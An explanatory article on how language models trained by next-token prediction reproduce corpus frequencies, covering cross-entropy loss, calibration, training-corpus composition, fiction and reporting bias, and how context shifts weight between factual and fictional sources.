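# How Next-Token Prediction on Internet Text Mixes Common and Fictional Outcomes

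## How a language model learns to continue text

A language model is a computer program that takes an opening and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. It can write text of any length by picking one piece at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the opening and repeating the process. ChatGPT and its competitors use large neural networks of this type. Developers train these networks mainly by having them read part of an existing text and predict what follows, trillions of times. The training text, called the corpus, comes mostly from the internet for the largest models, with news, fiction, errors, jokes and speculation mixed together.

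A network that learned next-token prediction perfectly would give each possible continuation of a text a probability equal to its frequency in the corpus. If one in a hundred continuations of a passage comes from a ghost story, the network would give that continuation a probability of one per cent. The proof is short but needs a few definitions.

### Tokens, scores and probabilities

Language models read and predict text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Most developers choose the vocabulary, or list of tokens, by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair. Common words therefore end up as one token, while "hippopotamus" may take several. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 196,608 tokens for its own model and 200,019 for OpenAI's gpt-oss. The vocabulary depends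 on how often each sequence of characters appears in the text used to build it. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a 200,000-token vocabulary fitted to a sample of about 10 billion tokens, in which languages other than English were scarcer than in the final training data.

The tokens that the model has read so far form the context. From it the network computes one real number for each token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, describes the usual construction: the network compresses the context into a single vector, each token has a vector of its own, and the logit is the inner product of the two. A function named softmax then turns logits into probabilities. If z(v) is the logit of token v, its probability is

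q(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)),

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. The exponential makes each score positive and the division makes them add up to 1. With three candidates and logits of 4.5, 2.2 and 0, the exponentials are about 90, 9 and 1, which gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing.

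The chain rule of probability extends this from one token to a whole text:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

If the next token has probability 0.9, the one after it 0.3 and the third 0.8, the three together have probability 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.216. A special end-of-text token lets the model assign a probability to stopping. This multiplication rule holds for any distribution over sequences, as Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, so working one token at a time does not by itself rule out any kind of text.

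This training is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, uses the term "base model" in *the persona selection model* for a network that has only been pretrained. Given a question, a base model may answer it or add more questions, because lists of questions also occur in the corpus. An assistant is the same network after post-training, which is further training on example answers and rewards that makes it complete the assistant's side of a dialogue. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 8 trillion tokens for the pretraining of SmolLM3, a small open model, and 37.5 billion for its post-training, about 0.5% as many. Post-training still changes the probabilities, so the theory of pretraining applies in full only to the base model.

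### The loss and its minimum

During pretraining, the model's input at each position is the real text up to that point, even if the model would have continued it differently. The model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and its loss at that position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. The loss is 0.105 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) for a probability of 0.9 and 4.6 nats for a probability of 0.01. The average over all positions in the corpus is the cross-entropy loss, and training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce it.

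Take an invented case. Suppose the words "The glass slipped from the table and" occur 1,000 times in a corpus. The next token is "shattered" in 900 cases, "bounced" in 90 and "floated" in 10 (for simplicity, each is a single token). Write p(w) for the corpus frequency of a token and q(w) for the model's probability. The average loss over the 1,000 cases is

L(q) = −Σ p(w) ln q(w) = −0.9 ln q(shattered) − 0.09 ln q(bounced) − 0.01 ln q(floated).

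The table compares two models. The first matches the frequencies, and the second gives "floated" a probability of one in a million and divides the rest between the other two in the same ratio as before.

| Next token | Corpus cases | Matching model | Contribution to loss | Near-zero model | Contribution to loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shattered | 900 | 0.90 | 0.095 | 0.909 | 0.086 |
| bounced | 90 | 0.09 | 0.217 | 0.091 | 0.216 |
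| floated | 10 | 0.01 | 0.046 | 0.000001 | 0.138 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1 | 0.358 | 1 | 0.440 |

The near-zero model's loss is about 0.01 nats lower on each of the 990 ordinary cases, or about 10 nats in total, but 9.2 nats higher on each of the ten "floated" cases, or 92 in total. Setting the probability of "floated" too high also raises the loss, which is about 0.382 when "floated" is at 0.05 and the other two probabilities are scaled down to fit.

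No choice of q beats p itself. The loss splits into two parts,

L(q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q), where H(p) = −Σ p(w) ln p(w) and KL(p‖q) = Σ p(w) ln [p(w)/q(w)].

H(p) is the entropy of the corpus continuations. It does not contain q, so training cannot change it. The other part is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q lies from p. For every positive x, ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Put x = q(w)/p(w) and sum over the tokens that occur in the corpus after this context:

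−KL(p‖q) = Σ p(w) ln [q(w)/p(w)] ≤ Σ [q(w) − p(w)] ≤ 0.

The last step holds because the p(w) add up to 1 and the q(w) add up to at most 1. So the divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q(w) = p(w) for every token. In the example, H(p) is 0.358, and the near-zero model's excess of 0.082 is its divergence.

*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) states the general result that the loss is lowest only when the model's prediction matches the true distribution of next tokens for every context that occurs. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) rewrites the loss of a whole training set as a sum over distinct contexts, each weighted by its frequency. The argument for one context then applies to all of them together, provided the network is flexible enough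 to fit each one.

Training approaches this minimum in small steps. In a single case, a step raises the logit of the token that occurred in proportion to 1 − q and lowers every other logit in proportion to that token's own q. The loss has no separate penalty for the other tokens. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) notes that their probabilities fall only because softmax forces all the probabilities to add up to 1. Over the 1,000 glass cases, the upward and downward pushes on each logit balance when q(w) equals p(w). When "floated" has a probability of 0.01, ten cases push its logit up with a strength of 0.99 each and 990 push it down with a strength of 0.01 each. Both totals are 9.9, so the probability stays at 0.01.

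Statisticians call this procedure maximum likelihood because it chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. By the chain rule, the probability a model gives a corpus is the product of the probabilities it gives each token, given the tokens before it. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the total loss over the corpus is minus the logarithm of the corpus's probability. The matching model gives the 1,000 recorded continuations a probability more than 10³⁵ times higher than the near-zero model does.

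The same objective can be described as minimising the forward Kullback-Leibler divergence from the corpus to the model. *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) proves that, over the whole data distribution, the loss and this divergence differ only by the entropy, which is constant. "Forward" means that the corpus distribution comes first and supplies the weights. The near-zero model has a forward divergence of 0.082, but its reverse divergence, which is weighted by the model's distribution, is only about 0.010. The model hardly ever produces "floated", so its error there gets little weight. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains the asymmetry in terms of coding. Cross-entropy is the average length of a message about what the corpus contains, written in a code built for the model's distribution. The matching model needs 0.52 bits per glass case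 and the near-zero model needs 0.63. To have a low forward divergence, a model must cover everything that occurs in the corpus, including rare continuations.

Every quantity in these formulas is a corpus frequency or a model probability. Aboulalaâ writes that "no term in its objective refers to the world". The loss and its minimum would be the same whether the ten "floated" cases came from fairy tales, a joke, or accurate reports by astronauts in orbit. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) accordingly classes pretraining as distribution estimation, separate from the task of giving a correct response. Truth can affect the result only through the corpus. Where accurate statements are the more frequent continuation, they get the higher probability.

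The loss also depends on a text's exact wording, not only its meaning. Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Tokens* that it treats "mother" as an error wherever the text has "mom". This is true of a single case, but over many cases the loss is lowest when each wording gets a probability that matches its share of the cases. The objection is therefore probably more about how efficiently a network learns than about what a perfect one would learn. Still, the probability of an outcome is split among its phrasings. If 300 of the 900 "shattered" cases had read "broke" instead, no single token would have a probability of 0.9, although glasses would break just as often in the corpus.

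### Why counting is not enough

An n-gram model estimates corpus frequencies from a table of counts, without a neural network. It takes the last n − 1 tokens of the context, finds every place where they occur in the corpus, and divides the number of times a given token follows them by the total number of occurrences. This method breaks down for long contexts because almost every long context is missing from the corpus. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵³ possible sequences of ten tokens, and no corpus contains more than a tiny fraction of them.

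Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, tested how well counting predicts the next token. They indexed 360 billion tokens of the Pile, a public corpus, after removing documents that overlapped heavily with their test texts. For each position in human-written test documents, they looked up the longest ending of the context that appeared in the index. The median match was 7 tokens long, including the next token, so the typical context had a precedent in the corpus only for its last six tokens. A 5-gram model, which looks back four tokens, predicted the next token correctly 29% of the time. Their unlimited version, which uses the longest match available, reached 47%.

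Their results also show a problem with probabilities based on counts. At more than half of all positions, the longest match had only one continuation in the corpus, so counting gives that continuation a probability of 1 and everything else 0. The real text continued that way at about 75% of those positions, so counting gave the actual continuation a probability of 0 at the other 25%. The longest match for a sentence about a glass may well have been followed only by "bounced", and ruling out every other outcome would be a poor forecast.

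A neural network handles a new context by its resemblance to old ones. Aboulalaâ explains that contexts with similar continuations get similar vectors. The logits depend on the context only through its vector, so what the network learns from "The glass slipped from the table and" also affects its predictions after "The porcelain cup slid off the counter and", even if the second context never appears in the corpus. When a context is missing from the corpus, there is no frequency to match, so the model extrapolates from contexts with similar vectors. Training determines which contexts those are.

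A language model may not reach the optimum, where its predictions match the true next-token probabilities, so its loss should be measured rather than assumed to be low. Saunshi and colleagues call reaching the optimum impractical. They show that a softmax model whose vectors have fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens, as is normal, is only guaranteed to match certain weighted sums of the true probabilities. Bachmann and Nagarajan found a more drastic failure when they trained networks to find a path through a small star-shaped graph, where the correct first step depends on where the path ends. Both designs they tried failed on new graphs of the same kind. During training, the networks saw the true path so far, so they could learn a shortcut for the later steps that needed no planning. This left too little signal for learning the first step. The task is artificial, and they only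 conjecture that story-writing and other tasks that need planning suffer in the same way.

### Calibration

A model has token-level calibration if its probabilities agree with observed frequencies across many predictions. For example, among all the cases where it gives the next token a probability of 70%, that token comes next about 70% of the time. This property is weaker than matching every frequency, and easier to attain and test. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that base models typically have it.

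The loss encourages calibration because a miscalibrated model could lower its loss with a simple correction. Suppose that whenever a model gives its top token a probability of 70%, that token follows in only 60% of cases. Lowering the 70% to 60% in all those cases, and scaling up the alternatives to fill the gap, cuts the average loss there by about 0.023 nats, without requiring a better understanding of any single context. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves, for a broad class of losses that includes cross-entropy, that a predictor is close to calibrated if and only if no simple adjustment of its outputs can reduce its loss by much. The model does not have to be near the global optimum. It is plausible that training large networks leaves little to gain from such adjustments, but this remains an assumption.

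A model can be calibrated and still be nearly useless, for example if it ignores the context and gives every token its overall frequency in the corpus. Calibration also concerns only how often words appear in text. If a calibrated model gives "floated" a probability of 1%, then "floated" follows in about 1% of such passages, but this does not establish how often real glasses float.

A model that is calibrated on human text can still become unstable when it continues its own output. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared base models' average uncertainty over text they had generated with their loss on human text. The two figures should agree, but the uncertainty rose above the loss as the generated text grew longer. On Wikipedia passages and short stories, models with around 70 billion parameters drifted almost as much as far smaller ones. Small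 errors in the predicted distribution add unfamiliar tokens to the context, so the model bases its next prediction on text that no human wrote.

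## What the training text reports, and how it differs from what happens

A real event appears in a corpus only if someone writes about it, a web crawler finds the page, and the developers' filters keep it. People also write about events that never happened. The proportion of dropped glasses that shatter can therefore be very different in the corpus than in real life, and a model that fits the corpus perfectly will reproduce the proportion in the corpus.

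### What a scraped corpus contains

Commercial developers rarely describe their training data in detail, so outsiders learn about such data mainly from open corpora. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes an English corpus of about three trillion tokens. The corpus uses the same kinds of sources as earlier ones so that researchers can study how training text affects a model.

| Source | Type of text | Tokens (billions) | Share of tokens |
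|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | web pages | 2,479 | 81.0% |
| GitHub | code | 411 | 13.4% |
| Reddit | social media | 89 | 2.9% |
| Semantic Scholar | scientific papers | 70 | 2.3% |
| Project Gutenberg | books | 6.0 | 0.2% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | encyclopedic | 4.3 | 0.1% |
| Total | | 3,059 | 100% |

Common Crawl is an archive that has gathered over 250 billion web pages since 2007. Some corpora, such as the 30-trillion-token RedPajama v2, consist entirely of text from Common Crawl. "Web pages" is the largest row of the table but the least informative, because it covers news sites, shop listings, blogs, forums and amateur fiction alike.

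Most of the raw archive never reaches a model. Soldaini and colleagues kept only pages that scored at least 0.5 on a test for English, and they removed paragraphs that recurred across many pages. These two steps cut the data from 175.1 terabytes to 27.7. They then removed text that showed signs of poor quality, such as paragraphs that did not end in punctuation, and deleted sentences that a classifier flagged as hateful or obscene. These rules filter text by language, repetition, form and tone, so a well-punctuated ghost story or false claim can pass them.

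Some of the first models of the current type learned largely from novels. Google's BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words, and OpenAI's early GPT models both used BookCorpus, a collection of free, self-published ebooks from the website Smashwords. Bandy and Vincent (2021) examined its files in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* and found that romance made up 26.1% of the books, fantasy 13.6%, science fiction 7.5% and vampire stories, filed separately, 5.4%. There was no significant amount of nonfiction. Only 7,185 of the 11,038 books were distinct, and six of them appeared five times each. Since the training loss counts every copy, the events in those six books counted five times as much as they would have without duplicates. According to *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026), OpenAI trained the first GPT on BookCorpus alone, so nearly everything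 that model learned about how events unfold came from fiction.

The share of fiction is much harder to establish for a modern web corpus. Soldaini and colleagues count tokens by source but give no figure for fiction. Project Gutenberg's 0.2% of tokens can't be used as an estimate, because the site includes histories and sermons as well as novels, and many stories are in the web pages and Reddit posts. The share is easier to measure in book collections. Roland and So cite a 2023 count by Alex Reisner in *The Atlantic*, which found that about a third of some 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA model were fiction.

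A Norwegian project allows a rough estimate of how much of one corpus is fiction. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes a corpus of 82.1 billion words, assembled with the help of the National Library of Norway, which has digitised almost every book in Norwegian. Fiction under publishers' control accounts for 5.3 billion of those words, or about 6%. Where a book had no genre label, a classifier with 98% accuracy supplied one. The total share of fiction must be higher, since the corpus's web pages and out-of-copyright books contain stories too. The figure probably does not apply to corpora like Dolma, because few developers have a national library to draw on.

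### Narrative without fiction

*Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (Johnson, Ash and colleagues, 2026) measures a related property, narrative, which it defines as a structured sequence of events that a narrator tells through an agent's perspective in a grounded setting. The events can be real or invented. The paper's dataset, NarraDolma, contains about 13 million three-sentence passages from 3.7 million Dolma documents, each scored on twelve features. Five features concern characters (emotion, thought, conflict, change, and "focalization", or how much a passage presents events from someone's point of view). Four concern the setting, including how firmly a passage is anchored in a time or place. Three concern events: how many there are, whether they form a sequence, and whether one leads to another.

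The team couldn't rate 13 million passages by hand, so it used models to score them. One author rated 400 passages, and two other people rated some of the same passages as a check. The team then had Gemma, an open language model from Google, label 25,000 passages, and trained two small classifiers to imitate Gemma's labels. On passages with human ratings, the classifier for characters and setting had an average agreement of 0.68 with the human rater, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two humans agreed with each other at 0.75 on characters and 0.69 on setting. The classifier is therefore a reasonable substitute for a second human reader, though it does worse on some features, such as sensory detail (0.52).

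Reddit posts and Project Gutenberg books score high on focalization and conflict and lower on anchoring in time, while Wikipedia has the opposite profile. Among topics, history scores high on time and low on focalization, and literature and social life show the reverse. Writing about crime and law has plenty of conflict but is seldom told from anyone's point of view. When Johnson and colleagues grouped web pages by format, creative writing, personal blogs, user reviews and comment sections all scored high on focalization. A truthful complaint about a hotel can therefore score much like a short story. A news report from Norwich Magistrates Court about a woman who punched someone over a handbag is among the most extreme passages on another of their scales.

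Texts from the same source also vary widely in how narrative they are. The standard deviation of scores within a single source is on average 96% of that across the whole dataset, and within a single format it is 89%. Wikipedia is more uniform, at 68%, while Reddit is more varied than the dataset as a whole.

NarraDolma does not show what share of the training text is fiction, or even what share is narrative. Johnson and colleagues deliberately drew three quarters of its passages from text that an earlier classifier had judged more likely than not to be narrative, and they left out code and scientific papers. This sampling distorts comparisons between sources less than it distorts totals. Even in this sample, which favors narrative, scores for character features cluster near 1, the bottom of a five-point scale, so most web text has no perceiving character in it.

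### Five ways to state what did not happen

A sentence such as "the glass floated" can be false about the world for several reasons, and they leave different traces in the text.

A novelist invents events and expects readers to know they are invented. Roland and So draw on the literary theorist James Phelan, who holds that readers of fiction enter the story while staying aware that someone made it up. Much of that awareness comes from the book's cover, the shelf it sits on or the menu of the website that hosts it. A plain-text file may include none of these, and a passage from the middle of a novel often has no sign that it is fiction except its style.

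A witness who misremembers an accident believes what they write, so their account reads like one from a witness who remembers it correctly. A lie also reads like an honest report, because the liar imitates one on purpose. Jokes depend on the reader noticing that the claim is absurd, and many give no other sign that it is false.

Hypotheses are the easiest to recognise, since English usually marks them with words like "if", "would" or "might". The annotation rules of Johnson and colleagues use this marking to exclude hypothetical events, along with negated and future ones, from the count of events in a passage, but they do count a ghost's footsteps in a novel. The marking can get lost when a thought experiment opens with "suppose" and continues for three pages in the plain past tense.

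Errors and lies reduce a model's accuracy most directly because they appear in the same contexts as the truth, so the model divides probability between true and false continuations. Fiction more often appears in distinctive contexts, which a model can learn to recognise.

Many fictional outcomes could happen in real life. Roland and So quote a passage from a romance novel in which a man clenches his jaw, a woman in a hospital bed asks for pizza, and the painkillers send her to sleep. These events are invented but ordinary. Romance was the largest genre in BookCorpus, so much of what such a corpus adds to the training text is possible events that are unusually dramatic or well timed.

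### What novels change in a model

To isolate the effect of fiction, Roland and So trained one version of BERT on two billion words of Wikipedia and another on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels, which they had collected from Smashwords, as was done for BookCorpus. BERT predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it, while next-token models continue a text from left to right, but both use the same cross-entropy loss for each word.

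On novels that neither version had seen, the Wikipedia version predicted 54% of hidden words correctly and the mixed version 66%. The loss was 2.38 nats per word for the Wikipedia version and 1.66 for the mixed version, so the mixed version typically gave the right word about twice as much probability. On unseen Wikipedia articles the mixed version did slightly worse, at 63% against 65%, perhaps partly because it was trained on a quarter less of Wikipedia. It was still better on those articles at a couple of dozen words, including "you", "she", "could", "would", "know" and "nothing", but worse at first names such as "Michelle".

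The two versions also produced very different sentences. The Wikipedia version wrote about elections, government offices, birds' nests and chart positions. About half of the mixed version's sentences contained dialogue, and another quarter described what characters did or thought, although novels had supplied only a quarter of its training words. This may be partly because sentences in novels are short (the median in BookCorpus is 11 words), so a quarter of the words makes up more than a quarter of the sentences. The sample was only fifty sentences, and the method used to generate them favours common words, so the exact proportions deserve little weight.

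The Wikipedia version had no fiction in its training data, but it still produced false output. One of its sentences reports elections to the Lok Sabha in British India in 1902. The Lok Sabha is the lower house of independent India's parliament, and it first met in 1952. The model had combined encyclopedic phrases into a description of an event that never took place.

de la Rosa and colleagues tested the effect of fiction on practical tasks, with much larger models. They trained a model of 7 billion parameters on the part of their corpus that excluded protected books and most protected newspapers. They then continued its training separately on different sets of protected text, for 10,000 steps each, and scored every resulting model on 28 tasks in Norwegian. Newspapers raised the average score by 6.37% and nonfiction books by 3.22%. Fiction lowered it by 1.40%, the only decline among all the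 sets they tried. The model with extra fiction did excel at one thing, which was writing more varied text.

The experiment is too limited to show that stories make models less reliable. The 1.40% drop is in an average across nine skills, including translation, summarisation, reading comprehension and truthfulness, so it doesn't measure how often the model makes false statements. The fiction set was also less than half the size of the nonfiction set, so with equal numbers of training steps, the fiction model probably repeated its books more often. The tasks also mostly test what models learn from nonfiction. De la Rosa and colleagues call for new tests of creative writing and plot understanding, where training on novels would be more likely to help.

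### Reporting bias

A corpus without a single invented sentence would still give a distorted picture, because people choose what to write about. This gap between how often people write about things and how often the things happen is called reporting bias. Some simple bookkeeping makes it clearer. Let h be the number of times that an outcome happens, r the average number of times that people write about each occurrence, and u the number of texts that describe the outcome without its having happened. The number of mentions in the corpus is then

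N = h × r + u.

In the invented corpus, a falling glass shatters 900 times, bounces 90 times and floats 10 times. The floating comes from ten fairy tales. If people report one in ten breakages but only one in a hundred bounces, since a glass that survives is hardly worth mentioning, the other counts come from 9,000 breakages and 9,000 bounces, and a falling glass breaks half the time. If people instead report one in ten bounces, the same counts come from 9,000 breakages and 900 bounces, and a glass breaks about 91% of the time. A model that matches the counts gives "shattered" a probability of 0.9 in both cases.

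Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, trace the bias to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and leave out the obvious. They credit Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme (2013) with measuring the effect through counts of word sequences and finding it especially relevant to internet text. In their own example, most people would say that bananas are typically yellow, but "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's corpus of scanned books. "Green banana" therefore makes up about 81% of the combined uses of the two phrases.

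The pattern holds for many objects besides bananas. Paik and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of eleven colours. They also counted how often a colour word comes directly before each object's name in books. It did so in about 20% of mentions of things that come in almost any colour, such as shirts and cars, but in under 6% of mentions of things with one typical colour, such as carrots. Writers mention a colour when the reader could not have guessed it, and for things with one typical colour, that is often because the colour is unusual.

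Paik and colleagues gave 14 text-only models sentences such as "Most bananas are ..." and compared the probabilities of the eleven colours. The models' results correlated with the counts from books at about 0.63 but with people's ratings at only 0.40 to 0.43. On average, the models exaggerated the bias. Their colour rankings were about 5% further from people's ratings than the raw counts were for objects with one typical colour, and about 6% further for objects with a few typical colours. For objects that can be any colour, the models were very slightly closer. People's ratings are estimates rather than counts of real objects, but they are surely a better guide to colour than the counts from books.

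However, these averages combine models with different results. The best version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, came closer to people's ratings than the book counts did for all three kinds of object. The best version of GPT-2 did so only for objects that can be any colour. So a model does not have to repeat or worsen the bias of its corpus. One plausible explanation is that a model that generalises well can combine colour adjectives with other evidence, such as recipes, advice on ripeness and comparisons ("as yellow as a banana"), whereas a table of counts for two-word phrases includes only the adjectives.

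All 14 models are tiny by current standards. Besides generalising better from text, models can also learn about colour from images. Paik and colleagues tested CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on images and their captions. A small network trained on 311 of the objects used CLIP's internal representations to predict the colours of new objects with a correlation of 0.64, compared with 0.54 for GPT-2 and 0.55 for RoBERTa under the same conditions. Photographs have biases of their own, but a photograph of a fruit bowl records that the bananas are yellow whether or not the photographer thinks the colour is worth mentioning.

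### Likely, unlikely and impossible events

*Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) goes beyond the narrow case of colours to test whether models give plausible events more probability than implausible ones. It uses 1,215 pairs of short sentences in three sets. In the main set, both sentences in a pair have the same words in a different order. For example, "The teacher bought the laptop" is paired with "The laptop bought the teacher", which is impossible, and "The nanny tutored the boy" is paired with "The boy tutored the nanny", which is possible but unlikely. Because the words are the same, a model cannot succeed just by preferring common words.

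For models that predict the next token, a sentence's score is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. For BERT and RoBERTa, Kauf and colleagues used a similar sum over hidden words. A model gets a pair right if it gives the plausible sentence the higher score, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. The human figures come from ratings of how likely each event is in the real world. The table covers 128 pairs of the laptop type and 129 of the nanny type.

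| Model | Possible against impossible | Likely against unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| MPT (30 billion parameters) | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| GPT-2 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| RoBERTa | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| BERT | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Humans | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Every model is close to the human level on impossible events and clearly below it on unlikely ones. The human score is perfect partly because Kauf and colleagues excluded participants who did not rate the possible events at least one point higher than the impossible ones. People also found the unlikely events less clear-cut. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible difference, the two ratings in a pair differed by an average of 0.78 for the laptop type and 0.38 for the nanny type. But people were only slightly less accurate on the unlikely events, while the five models lost 13 to 22 percentage points.

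Kauf and colleagues examined whether the laptop pairs are easy for a superficial reason. Buying requires a living buyer, so a model could reject the impossible sentence by learning which kinds of noun go with which verbs, without any grasp of events. They concluded that neither the difference between living and lifeless things nor the choice of words fully explains the gap.

Reporting bias may well contribute to it. Laptops never buy anything, and writers have little reason to say that they do, so both h and u in the formula above are close to zero. A boy seldom tutors his nanny, but someone who sees it happen has a reason to write it down, and a novelist has a reason to invent it. Writers have no such reason to mention a nanny who helps with homework. The counts for likely and unlikely events in the text are therefore closer together than the events' real frequencies, so a model has less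 evidence for telling them apart. Kauf and colleagues note that how often events are reported is a poor guide to how often they happen, but their experiment does not isolate reporting bias as a cause.

To pass a pair, a model only has to rank the two sentences in the right order. It would pass if it made the nanny's lesson barely more probable than the boy's, even if the nanny's were a thousand times more common in life. The models did less well on a finer comparison across all the sentences. Their scores correlated with human ratings at 0.59 on average for the laptop type and at only 0.17 for the nanny type. Wording explains some of this weakness. Kauf and colleagues found that the scores generalised well from active to passive sentences but less well to synonyms, such as "The instructor purchased the computer".

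These models date from 2018 to 2023 (the paper's later revision added MPT). In a series of seven next-token models, even the smallest handled impossible events well, while accuracy on unlikely events rose steadily with the number of parameters. MPT, the largest, was still 11 percentage points less accurate than people. If the trend continued, current models should be considerably better at ranking such pairs, though better ranking would not by itself make their probabilities match how often the events occur.

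## How the context shifts weight between factual and fictional sources

The words "The glass slipped from the table and" could come from an accident report or a fairy tale. The preceding text usually makes one source much more likely than the other, and a model that fits its corpus well adjusts the probability that the next word is "floated" accordingly.

### The mixture formula

Sort every document in the corpus by source, meaning the kind of document or writer it comes from. Suppose that a context c occurs n(s) times in source s and N times in the whole corpus, and that the continuation w follows it m(s) times in source s. The corpus frequency of w after c is then

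Σ m(s) / N = Σ [n(s)/N] × [m(s)/n(s)],

where the sums run over the sources that contain the context. Here n(s)/N is the share of the context's occurrences that come from source s, and m(s)/n(s) is the frequency of the continuation within that source. Written as probabilities, this is

P(w | c) = Σ P(s | c) × P(w | c, s).

Statisticians call such a distribution a mixture, and P(s | c) is the weight of source s. The formula only regroups counts, so it is exact for any way of sorting the corpus, but it is informative only when the sources differ. Sorting by day of the week, for example, would be useless, because glasses presumably float as often in Monday's texts as in Tuesday's.

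The invented corpus with its 1,000 falling glasses can serve again, now with two sources. Factual text supplies 95% of the passages and continues with "floated" once in 2,000 cases, perhaps in a report from a space station. Fantasy supplies the other 5% and continues with "floated" in 19% of cases. The probability of "floated" is then

0.95 × 0.0005 + 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.000475 + 0.0095 ≈ 0.01,

which is the 1% of the original example. Fantasy contributes about 95% of that total from a twentieth of the passages.

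Adding a sentence before the one about the glass changes the weights of the sources. By Bayes' rule, each source's new weight is its old weight times the probability of the added sentence in that source, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. A sentence about a wizard's tower might be 50 times more likely in fantasy than in factual text. Fantasy's weight would then rise from 0.05 to (0.05 × 50) / (0.05 × 50 + 0.95), or about 72%. A sentence about an insurance claim might be 50 times more likely in factual text, which would cut fantasy's weight to about 0.1%. The table assumes that the added sentence affects the probability of "floated" only by changing the weights of the sources.

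| Added sentence | Weight of fantasy | Probability of "floated" | Weight of fantasy after "floated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times likelier in factual text | 0.1% | 0.07% | 29% |
| None | 5% | 1.0% | 95% |
| 50 times likelier in fantasy | 72% | 14% | 99.9% |

A weighted average always lies between the values that go into it. The probability of "floated" therefore stays between 0.05%, its frequency in factual text, and 19%, its frequency in fictional text, however factual or fantastical the opening is.

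The last column matters when a model writes its own text, because each token it picks becomes part of the context. If it picks "floated" with no opening, the weight of fantasy jumps from 5% to 95%, and the next sentence may well introduce a fantasy element such as a witch. After the insurance claim, the same pick raises the weight of fantasy only to 29%, and the most likely continuation is a serious account of a glass that really floated.

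### How much text it takes

Evidence about the source builds up one token at a time. Each new token multiplies fantasy's weight relative to factual text by the token's probability in fantasy divided by its probability in factual text, given the tokens so far. If every token of an opening were 20% more likely in fantasy, five tokens would give a factor of about 2.5, which raises the probability of "floated" from 1% to about 2%. About 22 tokens would give the factor of 50 used above, and 100 tokens would give a factor of more than 80 million.

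The evidence from real tokens is much less even than this, since one "dragon" gives as much evidence about the source as a great many instances of "the". But the arithmetic explains why a page of a novel leaves almost no doubt about what kind of text it is, while a one-line prompt can leave the weights close to each source's share of the corpus. The amount of fiction the developers included therefore matters most for short prompts.

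The weights can also shift back. A newspaper's book review may describe a dragon attack in one paragraph and give the hardback's price in the next, so a good predictor has to track the source within documents as well as between them.

### Implicit Bayesian inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used the same formula to explain how a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", OpenAI's GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability, although its developers did not explicitly train it to learn from examples. In this account, a hidden "concept", such as the usual order of facts in a short biography, governs each whole document and corresponds to a source in the mixture formula. A model has to infer the concept from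 a document's early tokens to predict the later ones well, and it can do the same with a prompt whose examples share a concept.

Write θ* for the concept behind the prompt and θ for a rival. After n examples, Bayes' rule has multiplied the rival's weight, relative to that of θ*, by exp(n × r), where

r = (1/n) × ln [P(prompt | θ) / P(prompt | θ*)].

If r settles at a negative number as the examples accumulate, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially. If r is −0.5, ten examples shrink the weight by a factor of about 150.

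But such a prompt is itself very unusual text. After "German", a biography goes on to an occupation, not to "Mahatma Gandhi", so each join between examples adds misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues prove that if every example contains enough evidence to outweigh its join, the model's top answer becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows. They measure the evidence in an example by adding up, over its tokens, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the right concept's predictions and the rival's, so longer examples help. Where two concepts are too similar to pass this test, their predictions are also similar, and the extra error from confusing them is roughly inversely proportional to the length of the examples.

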